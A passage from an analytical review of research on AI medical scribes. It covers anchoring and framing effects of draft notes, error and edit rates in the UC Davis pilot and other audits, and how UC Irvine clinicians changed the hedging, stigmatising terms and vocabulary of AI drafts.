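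The suggestions had no detectable effect on accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half a point for a partly correct diagnosis, interns averaged 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with an incorrect one. They were about equally confident in all three conditions.

Suggestions did shorten the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that a clinician considers as explanations. Interns listed an average of 1.85 alternatives without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with an incorrect one.

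A shorter list isn't necessarily worse. Interns who got a case wrong had considered about as many alternatives as those who got it right, and Staal and colleagues note that a suggestion may produce a more focused list. The interns also wrote their lists only after diagnosing all six patients, when they saw each letter again. Some may have left out a diagnosis because the letter already named it, which would shorten the list even if they had considered just as many diagnoses.

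The experiment was small. Of the 97 people who opened the survey, 44 finished it, and the accuracy results come from 39 of them. A rough calculation from the published averages and spread suggests that a wrong suggestion could have changed the average score by anywhere from -0.10 to +0.20. Results for individual cases were inconsistent. All 12 interns who saw no suggestion recognised heart failure, but only 11 of 16 did when the letter correctly suggested it. For ovarian torsion, 2 of 12 interns were right without a suggestion and 6 of 12 with the correct one.

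Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperience protected the interns, because beginners reason through a case deliberately while experienced doctors recognise patterns. The simulator results count against that explanation, since the students were also beginners and made mistakes more often than the physicians.

The form of the task may explain more. The referral letter gave the interns the clinical facts, whereas the students in the simulator had to ask for them, and a wrong diagnosis could affect what they asked. A doctor who reviews a scribe's draft after a visit is closer to the interns' position, having already asked the questions. A colleague who reads the signed note before meeting the patient is closer to the students' position.

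### The same facts in different words

A text can also steer its readers without naming a diagnosis. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 39 emergency physicians to read one of two versions of a written case that suggested a pulmonary embolism. One version opened with the familiar clues in medical terms, such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same findings through the text as "blood-tinged sputum" and a heart rate of 110.

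Which version physicians read affected whether they listed an embolism among their top three diagnoses. Among the 32 who listed it, the odds of putting it first were about 14 times as high for those who had read the version with prominent clues, but with so few physicians the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 86. The researchers could conclude little from a second case, about a lung-scarring disease, because only 9% of the physicians thought of the disease at all.

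Scribes routinely turn a patient's words into medical terms and decide what comes first, and Monick and Zhang tested this practice. The prominent clues in their test pointed towards the intended diagnosis, so the framing helped. The same technique could presumably make a wrong diagnosis more prominent.

Wording can also affect treatment. In another randomised experiment, 413 medical students and residents at a US academic medical centre read one of two notes about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical information. In the neutral note he "is not tolerating" his oxygen mask, while in the stigmatising one he "refuses" it. The stigmatising note also called his medicine a "narcotic" instead of an "opioid", cast doubt on his pain, and added irrelevant details such as time spent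 with friends outside a McDonald's.

Readers of the stigmatising note had a more negative attitude to the patient, scoring 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose weaker pain treatment for him after the stigmatising note, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, against 5.3 after the neutral one.

More than half of those who read the stigmatising note judged that its author had a negative attitude to the patient, and many could point to the phrases responsible. The slant still affected the group as a whole, although the experiment did not show whether the readers who noticed it resisted it better. The researchers took the stigmatising language from real records but put about 20 differences into one pair of notes, so a typical note would probably have a weaker effect. They also could not tell which differences mattered. A fact-check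 would have left most of the slant in place, as it would with stigmatising words in an AI draft.

### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Martínez and Martínez argue that researchers often confuse anchoring with confirmation bias. Anchoring concerns how much weight people give the first piece of information they get, which can sway them even when it is an irrelevant number. Confirmation bias is the tendency, once people favour a hypothesis, to look for evidence that supports it and discount evidence against it. A doctor anchored on heart failure could see a suspicious test result and still underestimate the chance of an embolism, while a doctor with confirmation bias might never order the test.

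Martínez and Martínez suggest that pausing before the final decision, or using a different starting point, may be enough to reduce anchoring. Confirmation bias often needs more demanding methods, such as looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

They treat lopsided test ordering as direct evidence of confirmation bias. In the triage study, doctors ordered fewer tests for embolism and more BNP tests when the field listed heart failure. By that standard, the study's finding looks at least as much like confirmation bias as the anchoring bias named in its title.

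But lopsided ordering is weaker evidence than Martínez and Martínez suggest. A doctor who thinks heart failure is likely will order a BNP test first, whether that belief came from the label, the patient or a careful examination. A low BNP result would also count against heart failure, so a doctor who orders the test is not just looking for support. Ly and colleagues did not know what each doctor suspected before reading the field, or whether the doctor read it. Their data therefore cannot separate the two biases from each other or from sound judgment.

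The simulator trial comes closer, because Meyer and colleagues recorded every question and test. Of the students who heard "embolism", 42% asked for a D-dimer test, compared with none of the students who heard no suggestion. Only 8% asked for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, compared with 27% of those who heard no suggestion. The ordering was again lopsided, and this time random assignment shows that the suggestion caused it.

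Yet the misled students typically asked only one question specific to embolism, so they hardly looked for evidence of it. Those who reached the right diagnosis had asked more about the chest pain, especially what it felt like and where it spread. Students who knew that these features are typical of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them. Many students seem to have stopped investigating too soon, which doctors call premature closure.

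Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading finding at the beginning or the end, and measured the time spent per word. Students should spend less time if the finding makes them stop early, which is premature closure, and more if it makes them weigh two diagnoses against each other. They concluded in favour of premature closure. Staal's interns were not faster when given a suggestion. They averaged 134 seconds with a correct suggestion, 140 with an incorrect one and 120 with none, though those differences could be due to chance.

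The referral-letter experiment cannot identify confirmation bias in the search for evidence, because the interns could not order tests or ask questions. It can show that a suggestion shortened their lists, but not why. The two wording experiments are evidence of framing, but they cannot distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias, because they did not record what readers believed beforehand or let them gather more evidence.

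Martínez and Martínez propose a cleaner test that compares a suggested diagnosis with a meaningless cue, such as telling a doctor that this is the 47th patient of the day. If the meaningless cue also shifted judgments, that would be evidence of pure anchoring. They consider it an open question whether the diagnoses that record systems display act as anchors or as hypotheses that doctors try to confirm.

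## Errors and edit rates in the UC Davis scribe pilot

People wrote the triage labels and referral letters in those studies. When an AI scribe writes the draft, the harm from relying on it depends on how often it is wrong. Taylor, Jost and colleagues measured this in a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026). They also obtained data on how much physicians changed the drafts before signing.

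The pilot ran in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered, 23 of them in family practice or internal medicine, and they produced 7,545 notes with the scribe. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts. Most rated fewer, so the final sample was 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the total.

### What the physicians found wrong

Physicians filled in a short online form about four types of error. When they found one, they rated how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

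| Type of error | What the form asked about | Example | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the physician would have included without the AI | No mention of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | False information that nobody had discussed | A history of osteoporosis with nothing to support it | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Real information from the visit that was out of place or attributed to the wrong person | A spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
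| Bias | Content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | None published | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Taylor and colleagues list their examples by severity, so the table matches them to types using the form's definitions.

Physicians had no concerns about 242 of the 356 drafts (68%). In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found at least one error they rated 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes, or an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the physician had not proposed it. Sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 3% to 8%. If 5.3% held for the whole two-month pilot, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with a potentially serious error.

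Omissions were the most common error, but physicians more often rated hallucinations as dangerous. They gave a 4 or 5 to 22% of the hallucinations and 11% of the omissions, though both figures come from fewer than ten cases.

The published rates leave out errors that physicians rated 0. One of these errors falsely recorded that the clinician had given advice about substance abuse. It misrepresented the patient's care, even though it may have posed little risk.

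Taylor and colleagues also gave each draft an overall quality score out of 4, with drafts losing up to one point for each type of error. A draft with the most dangerous kind of omission and no other errors would still score 3. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, although 19 contained a potentially serious error.

The form had no question about framing. The bias question came closest, but it asked only about unfair treatment of vulnerable groups.

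### How the vendor counted edits

The company that supplied the scribe compared each draft with the finished note and counted every word that the physician had added, substituted or deleted. It reported the share of the note that physicians had kept, which Taylor and colleagues converted into a share changed:

Edit rate = words added, substituted or deleted ÷ words in the finished note

Taylor and colleagues describe the result as the percentage of AI-generated words that physicians changed, but the formula counts words that the physician added and divides by the length of the finished note instead of the draft. An invented 400-word draft for the woman with chest tightness shows how the formula works.

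| What the doctor does (invented numbers) | Words edited | Words in finished note | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "no symptoms on exertion" to "some symptoms on exertion" | 1 | 400 | 0.25% |
| Deletes 100 words of small talk | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| Adds 100 words to support the bill | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Reads closely and finds nothing to change | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| Signs without reading | 0 | 400 | 0% |

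The one-word correction matters most to the patient but hardly affects the edit rate. Deleting 100 words also raises the rate more than adding 100 does, because deletion shortens the finished note.

Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply figures for only 960 individual notes, nearly all from family practice and internal medicine. The median edit rate was 9.0%, and half of the notes had rates between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

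Clinicians in Hawaii gave similar estimates of their own editing. In a pilot from December 2024 to February 2025, they reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, 2026).

### Unedited or unread?

Physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so a perfectly careful physician could have signed most drafts unchanged. The 14.9% therefore doesn't measure how many notes went unchecked.

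Physicians edited 85% of the notes with editing data, but reported a problem in only 32% of the drafts they rated. If the rated drafts were typical, physicians edited at least half of all drafts even though they had no problem to report.

The clearest case is otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), whose three physicians gave all 26 drafts they rated the maximum score. Yet in the 21 otolaryngology notes with editing data, the median edit rate was 34.4%, about four times the rate in family practice, where physicians did report errors. The samples are small and may not contain the same notes, but those edits can't have been mainly corrections of the errors listed on the form. Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they edited to follow their specialty's conventions and meet billing and legal needs, as well as to fix mistakes.

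None of this shows that physicians read the 143 unedited notes. If those notes contained errors as often as the rated drafts did, about 46 would have entered the record with a problem, including about eight with a potentially serious one. If physicians had instead read every draft carefully and left only the clean ones unedited, the number would be close to zero. The edit rate would be the same in both cases.

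Taylor and colleagues did not report whether the physicians corrected the errors they had rated, including the serious ones in those 19 drafts. The physicians rated drafts, not signed notes, and the team was still working out how to relate those ratings to the vendor's edit rates. An overall edit rate also doesn't show which content changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out the same limitation in earlier comparisons of AI text with reference notes.

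Time spent editing is another possible measure. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' active editing time on AI-assisted notes with their own time on conventional notes in 14 emergency departments in one US health system. The median difference was only 0.17 minutes (95% confidence interval −1.00 to +1.55). For AI-assisted notes, timing began at the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft appeared, so it left out any reading a doctor did before then. The researchers also excluded periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity.

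Kashiouris and colleagues also provide some of the evidence on copying that Corby could not find in 2025. Copied text appeared in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of conventional ones. Clinicians chose when to use the scribe and used it less often for the most urgent cases, so differences between patients may explain part of the gap.

### Remembering what the draft left out

On the form, physicians reported whether the draft omitted anything they would have included "if you had written/dictated it without the AI". They therefore had to imagine writing the note without a draft after they had already seen one. They answered from memory, usually on the day of the visit. The median delay was 3.9 hours, but a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours afterwards.

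The draft may have shaped what the clinicians thought was missing. If the doctor who saw the woman with chest tightness had forgotten her father's heart attack by the afternoon, a draft that left it out would have looked complete. Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University, told *Federal Practitioner* that the text around an omission "still reads coherently".

The bias could also go the other way. Physicians may overestimate how thorough their own notes would have been at the end of a clinic, and so report omissions that those notes would have had too.

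Audits that used scripts, transcripts or scoring rubrics give some reason to suspect that the UC Davis pilot undercounted omissions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compares three earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. At UC Davis, they made up 45% of the problems that physicians reported (64 of 142). The comparison is rough because the UC Davis form recorded each type of error at most once per draft, and the audits used different software and conversations.

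### Raters who were not at the visit

Raters who did not take part in a visit have no memory of it that a draft could influence, and no stake in the note from having signed it. The 2026 Veterans Health Administration study, which Ashok Reddy and colleagues published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, used such raters. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from audio recordings of the same five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them.

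The visits covered back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of a patient with heart failure. Two included non-English accents, one had background noise, and one had speech through a medical mask. The raters used a modified version of a standard questionnaire on note quality, with ten items and a maximum score of 50.

Human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was widest for back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 and AI notes averaged 20.3, which is about 2 out of 5 per item. Across all cases, AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, by more than a point on each.

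Smaller comparisons have favoured the AI. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes were slightly less accurate, but they did best on thoroughness and organisation, two of the qualities on which AI notes were weakest in the veterans' study. In *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, unedited AI notes beat handwritten notes in 48 of 49 encounters and tied in the other.

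Differences in the human notes used for comparison may explain much of this disagreement. In the veterans' study, clinicians wrote notes from a recording as a separate task outside a working clinic. The outpatient study used notes from ordinary practice, which have errors of their own. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. A draft with an omission may still be more complete than the note the doctor would otherwise have written.

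The veterans' study has limits too. Its 18 clinicians were spread over five cases, so each human average comes from only a few people. The researchers' contracts with the vendors barred them from reporting results for individual products, so readers can't tell whether one or two very poor scribes pulled down the AI average.

It also tested drafts that nobody had edited. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told *Federal Practitioner* that researchers had not examined "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". *For the record*, a review of clinical voice technology, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those errors may be easier to catch, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look wrong, whereas a sentence invented by an AI scribe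 can look normal.

### How much research there is

Researchers have studied scribes' effects on clinicians' workload much more than on their judgment. Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell at the University of Edinburgh searched three databases in March 2026 for work on how health services are adopting scribes. According to Medical Economics, they screened 1,333 results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies. The UC Davis and veterans' studies came out on 17 April, after the search.

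The Edinburgh researchers did not search preprints or follow up citations, so 13 is not a complete count. Their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces, according to epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* mentions clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. These reports are anecdotal, and it is hard to know how often doctors forget patients whose notes they typed themselves. The review calls for studies comparing errors in AI drafts with those in human notes.

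### Newer scribes

The results published in 2026 mostly describe older software. The UC Davis drafts date from the summer of 2024. *Federal Practitioner* reports that the veterans' study was part of a government "technology sprint", probably the one described in Microsoft's *DAX Copilot—AI-powered solution wins AI Tech Sprint to reduce clinician burnout* (2024), which began in January 2024 and ended with awards that May. If so, that study's scribes were about two years old when the results appeared.

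Fox and colleagues tested more recent products in June and August 2026. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or invented consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed most important. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes.

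That is almost the same as the 32% of UC Davis drafts with a reported problem. Omissions affected 15.4% of the newer notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis. These similar rates don't show that scribes failed to improve in two years, because the count depends heavily on how strict the review is. Fox and colleagues had one of the models reassess the same candidate errors in a fifth of the notes, this time keeping any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%.

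Clinicians who checked samples of the findings leaned towards the looser standard. Two of them, one an author of the study, judged 32 of 33 confirmed errors to be genuine, as well as all 13 that the models had rejected. They may have been right, or may have tended to accept whatever the software flagged. Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation, though they released their method for others to repeat.

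The scribes were also tested without access to a patient record, and some made up names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system might have supplied. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

Many of the remaining errors would be harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong name. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. One repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient but kept the advice based on it. Some notes also presented plans as completed actions, which could start diagnostic momentum even before a colleague copied anything from them. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram with reception, but the note recorded it as done that day. The next doctor to read that note might look for the result or assume that somebody had already checked it.

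## What clinicians change in AI drafts at UC Irvine

An edit rate measures only the amount of editing. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine (UC Irvine) compared tens of thousands of AI-drafted note sections with the text that clinicians signed, to find out whether editing made the wording more certain, more stigmatising or more medical.

The drafts come from a pilot that began in late 2023 and tested two commercial AI scribes in the health system's outpatient clinics. The scribes could draft four sections of a note: the history, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Clinicians chose which sections to insert and then edited them. The resulting studies use overlapping sets of notes, so agreement between their findings isn't independent confirmation.

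### Kept, replaced, dropped or inserted

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, matched each draft sentence with the most similar sentence in the signed text. If the similarity score was 97 or more, they treated the sentence as kept. A score from 75 up to 97 meant that the clinician had replaced part of it. Draft sentences with no match counted as dropped, and signed sentences with no match counted as inserted. An invented draft for the woman with chest tightness could produce all four:

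| AI draft | Signed text | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "She has burning chest discomfort after meals." | "She has burning chest discomfort after meals." | Kept |
| "The discomfort is likely due to reflux." | "The discomfort is possibly due to reflux." | Replaced |
| "She has been busy with her garden." | | Dropped |
| | "Tightness on the stairs raises concern for angina." | Inserted |

In 62,811 pairs of sections, clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, replaced 52,542 and inserted 165,939. The main results on certainty cover only the replaced sentences, because each of those has an earlier version to compare it with. This leaves out most of the rewriting. If the doctor deleted the sentence about reflux and typed "I am more worried about her heart", the software would record one dropped sentence and one inserted sentence, so the main certainty results would omit the biggest change of mind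 in the note.

The matching also appears to depend on wording, not position. A doctor who moved the mention of the stairs from the bottom of the history to the top would change its framing, but every sentence would still count as kept.

### From "likely" to "possibly"

Zhou and colleagues searched the replaced text for 536 hedging terms, words and phrases that signal how sure the writer is. Three reviewers had labelled each term as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither. Clinicians made no hedging-related replacements in 89.5% of sections. By this measure, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain, and in another 612 the changes had no overall direction.

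Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, more often than they made any other meaningful swap. In the woman's note, this would make reflux one of several explanations instead of the leading one, and give a colleague reading it more reason to consider her heart. The change would correct the draft's framing without altering the facts in the sentence.

Clinicians also described making such corrections. The Irvine team interviewed 30 clinicians, mostly heavy users of one AI scribe, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another found that the draft presented a diagnosis as confirmed unless the doctor said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it.

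It is less clear that clinicians hedge more than the drafts do overall. The reviewers labelled "likely" as a term that makes a statement less certain, so changing it to "possibly" replaces one uncertain term with another and probably scores as no shift. The list of uncertain terms also includes "or" and "if", so a doctor who adds "call if the pain returns" makes the note count as less certain.

Length is a bigger problem. Clinicians' replacements were longer than the wording they replaced, and longer text contains more of almost any kind of word. Dividing the published counts by the amount of text gives these rates:

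| Text | Hedging terms | Approximate words | Terms per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft wording that clinicians replaced | 6,990 | 239,000 | 2.9 |
| Clinicians' replacement wording | 10,381 | 342,000 | 3.0 |
| Text that clinicians inserted | 77,981 | 2,524,000 | 3.1 |

The rates are almost the same. The list has 386 terms that lean towards uncertainty and only 46 that lean towards certainty, so a longer sentence tends to score as less certain even if its author is no more doubtful. This may explain much of the gap between 3,440 and 2,516.

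The 77,981 hedging terms that clinicians inserted do not show that they made the drafts more cautious overall, because Zhou and colleagues did not count the hedging terms in the sentences that clinicians deleted. If those sentences contained hedging terms at a similar rate per word, clinicians could have deleted about as many as they inserted.

Clinicians may also hedge for reasons unrelated to what they believe about the patient. One interviewee had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Dermatologists' replacements moved furthest towards uncertainty, while urologists' and endocrinologists' moved towards certainty on average.

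### Words that can stigmatise

A companion study, *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), searched 66,297 pairs of draft and signed sections for 251 terms that earlier researchers had listed as judgmental or blaming. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed sections. Clinicians removed a term from 3,307 sections, or 23.2% of the drafts that had one. They added a new term to 5,453 sections, most of which had contained none.

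A word search found slightly more stigmatising language in the notes after clinicians edited them, but it did not judge context, and many of the words it looked for are usually harmless. "Control" and "believes" make up about half of all the matches in the drafts, and "control" appears in neutral phrases such as "good blood pressure control". The list also includes "failure", which would match "heart failure", and "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease.

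The most frequently introduced word was "states", as in "the patient states that the pain began on Monday". Some readers may take it as a hint that the doctor doubts the patient, but it is also a stock phrase in medical notes. Removals and additions of individual terms give a clearer picture than the totals:

| Listed term | Times clinicians removed it | Times clinicians added it |
|---|---|---|
| control | 1,101 | 831 |
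| believes | 619 | 481 |
| states | 67 | 1,176 |
| declined | 229 | 593 |
| reluctant | 35 | 134 |
| refused | 12 | 109 |

Clinicians removed "control" and "believes" more often than they added them. The increase came from other words, some of them more clearly negative. Clinicians added "refused", which is close to the wording that gave readers a worse opinion of the patient with sickle cell disease, nine times as often as they removed it. They also added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" (a patient who gives a confused or incomplete account) 11 times. But they removed "unpleasant" 20 times and "drunk" 13 times.

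These numbers are tiny in a set of more than 66,000 sections, and some of the additions may be accurate, as when a patient really did refuse a test. Still, they are the best evidence in the study that clinicians sometimes use a harsher framing than the AI draft. Improving a health system's scribe would not remove the terms its own staff type in.

Clinicians added "apparently" 853 times. In a sentence like "She apparently stopped her tablets", the word may be a careful way to mark second-hand information, or it may suggest that the doctor doesn't believe her. A word count isn't enough to confirm either reading.

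### Patients' words and medical terms

An AI scribe works from conversation, so its drafts may contain everyday words where a doctor would use technical ones. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, studied this difference in 71,173 pairs of draft and finalized note sections from 241 clinicians. They used a dictionary of 71,386 matches between everyday and medical terms, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension".

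The clinicians mostly cut text from the drafts. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and medical terms by 29.1%. If the clinicians had mainly been translating everyday language into medical terms, medical terms should have become more common.

Cho and colleagues counted a translation only when an everyday term disappeared from a section and its medical equivalent newly appeared there. They found 7,576 cases, in 5.8% of sections. These were only around 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. The most frequent swaps were among the least informative, such as "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug". "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in just 10 sections.

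The assessment and plan accounted for 59.3% of the translations, although it made up only about a third of the sections. Clinicians added an average of 9.2 medical terms to each assessment and plan, compared with 5.0 to each history. But they deleted a smaller share of the draft's everyday terms there, 34.7% compared with 43.5% in the history. It looks as if clinicians often built on the drafted plan rather than starting again.

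Most of these changes probably have little effect on a reader's judgment. For example, "osteoarthritis" and "degenerative arthritis" are the same disease. The earlier experiment with emergency physicians suggests that medical wording can matter, but a dictionary match cannot show whether these translations mattered.

### What happens to the assessment and plan

The word lists miss changes that a human reader would notice. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders read the edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They divided the edits into 713 passages and labelled each passage with every type of change it contained. Agreement between the coders was moderate.

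| What the clinician changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| How certain the text sounds | 4.1% |

Clinicians changed something about a diagnosis in a quarter of the passages, about six times as often as they changed its certainty. Many of these edits made a diagnosis more specific, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", meaning seizures that start in one part of the brain and resist treatment. Others changed the conclusion. In one case, the draft's diagnosis was dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, but the signed note had a suspected drug rash instead. The signed note also recorded a negative antibody test for diseases like dermatomyositis.

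Another draft planned to "definitively rule out or confirm AFib", an irregular heart rhythm. The clinician changed this to monitoring in a patient with no confirmed diagnosis of AFib. Both versions called for more investigation, but the signed one makes it harder for the next reader to mistake possible AFib for a history of AFib. If diagnostic momentum starts when a tentative diagnosis loses its qualifier, edits like this can prevent it.

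Where the draft had only brief general phrases, cardiologists added whether symptoms came on with exertion and how much activity the patient could manage. Edits like these would have put the stairs in the note about the woman with chest tightness. Clinicians also removed some patients' own explanations, such as a belief that symptoms came from a thyroid condition. That can stop a patient's guess from steering the next doctor, but it also removes a little of the patient's own account.

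In interviews, clinicians helped explain why the assessment and plan needs so much work. An AI scribe could list a keyword mentioned in passing as a separate diagnosis, or split one condition into several. A psychiatry clinician called the drafted assessments "severely lacking" because so much of the reasoning depends on what patients imply. In one note, the scribe presented the clinician's own diagnosis as something the patient had said.

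Two clinicians described a problem that resembles anchoring. When a patient corrected an earlier part of the story, the draft might keep the first version unless somebody restated the correction. Suppose the woman first says "only after dinner" and remembers the stairs ten minutes later. Unlike a doctor who heard the whole conversation, a colleague who read the unedited draft would not know which version to use.

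According to the interview study, the team's earlier quantitative analysis found that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing, and edited the assessment and plan most heavily. All 200 notes in the content analysis had edits, so it can't confirm how common editing was. The coders also didn't check whether the edits were correct. The switch from dermatomyositis to a drug rash may have fixed a mistake in the draft, or the doctor may have changed the diagnosis when the test result came back.

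### Do clinicians impose their own framing?

The evidence that some clinicians at UC Irvine do more than sign AI drafts comes mostly from the assessment and plan. There, clinicians changed diagnoses, restored qualifiers that they had spoken aloud and added specialist detail. On average, they deleted more than three sentences per section and inserted more than two.

Clinicians varied widely around this average. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the drafts' vocabulary. Most (175) were moderate editors, and 28 made much larger changes, probably by restructuring the whole draft. Four made no measured change to the vocabulary in any section. The three groups did not differ significantly by specialty, which suggests that personal habits matter more.

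But there is also evidence that most of the draft's framing survives. Signed sections averaged about 210 words in the stigmatising-language study, and clinicians added about 46 words per section in the hedging study, which drew on much the same notes. These averages suggest that nearly four-fifths of the words in a typical signed section came from the draft. Clinicians kept every listed stigmatising term in 77% of the drafts that contained any.

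The 89.5% figure can't be used to estimate how many drafts kept their original level of certainty. It is the share of sections in which clinicians neither added nor removed a hedging term within a replaced sentence. They may still have changed the certainty of those sections by dropping one sentence and inserting another, and across all the pairs they inserted an average of more than one hedging term per section.

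As with edit rates, a share of words does not measure how much the meaning changed. The most reasonable reading is that clinicians often correct the assessment and plan but keep much of the draft's wording and choice of what to include, especially in the history. This reading concerns where the text came from and does not establish whether the draft influenced anyone.

Some of the framing that clinicians left in the drafts may also have been their own. Interviewees described summing up the visit aloud at the end, or going through the plan problem by problem, so that the scribe would record it properly. The researchers would also need the recordings to separate the clinicians' framing from the software's.

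### Drafts with no signed text

The stigmatising-language study started with 98,331 pairs. Zhou and colleagues excluded 32,034 of them, almost a third, because the signed text was empty. The hedging study also excluded pairs with empty signed text.

Clinicians may have read, disliked and deleted some of these drafts. Rejecting a draft is the clearest way to resist its framing, so excluding rejected drafts would make clinicians look more accepting than they were. In other cases, the clinician may never have inserted the section. According to the interview study, some clinicians used only the sections they considered reliable. The text may also have ended up in another part of the record.

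Excluding the third of drafts that had no signed text could change the result substantially. Among the drafts that contained a listed term and had some signed text, 83% of the signed versions also contained a listed term. If the excluded drafts had such terms equally often, and clinicians had rejected every one, that share would fall to 56%, though this is an extreme assumption.

Many of the empty sections were probably drafts of test results, which clinicians may have had little reason to insert because the EHR already stores the results. Cho and colleagues, who do not mention excluding empty sections, had 6,832 results sections. The stigmatising-language study covered a slightly longer period but had only 2,873 after excluding empty ones. The stigmatising terms were rare in results sections, so the share of 83% would fall by less than in the extreme case.

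The same exclusion may help explain why the two studies' results on length seem to conflict. In the terminology study, clinicians cut more than a quarter of both kinds of terms, which suggests that signed notes were much shorter than the drafts. In the stigmatising-language study, the average section grew slightly, from 205 words to 210. Both results could be right if the terminology study counted empty sections as text that clinicians had removed and the stigmatising-language study left them out.

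### What the same clinicians wrote before

None of the Irvine studies includes a comparison with records written without an AI draft, so it is hard to tell whether the drafts influenced clinicians' wording. For example, thousands of drafts contained the word "control" and most clinicians left it in, but they also added it 831 times to sections whose drafts did not have it. Clinicians clearly use the word anyway, so keeping it is poor evidence of influence.

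Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) came closer to such a comparison at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They compared 6,026 outpatient notes from before and after the introduction of two scribes, matching each clinician's notes with their own earlier ones. With both scribes, the history became longer, its sentences lengthened and its wording became more predictable. The assessment and plan changed less, and the changes were less consistent.

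The change in the histories suggests that the scribe's style remained after review, since the histories should have looked much as they did before if clinicians had edited every draft back into their usual style. The assessment and plan changed less, which fits the Irvine finding that clinicians edit that section most. But Li and colleagues attribute the smaller change to the section's more fixed format, which would have limited the change even without any editing.

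The comparison was also not randomised, so other changes over the same period could have affected the notes. The study measured sentence structure, not which diagnosis came first or how the doctor treated the patient, and a history can become longer and smoother even if the doctor reaches the same conclusion.

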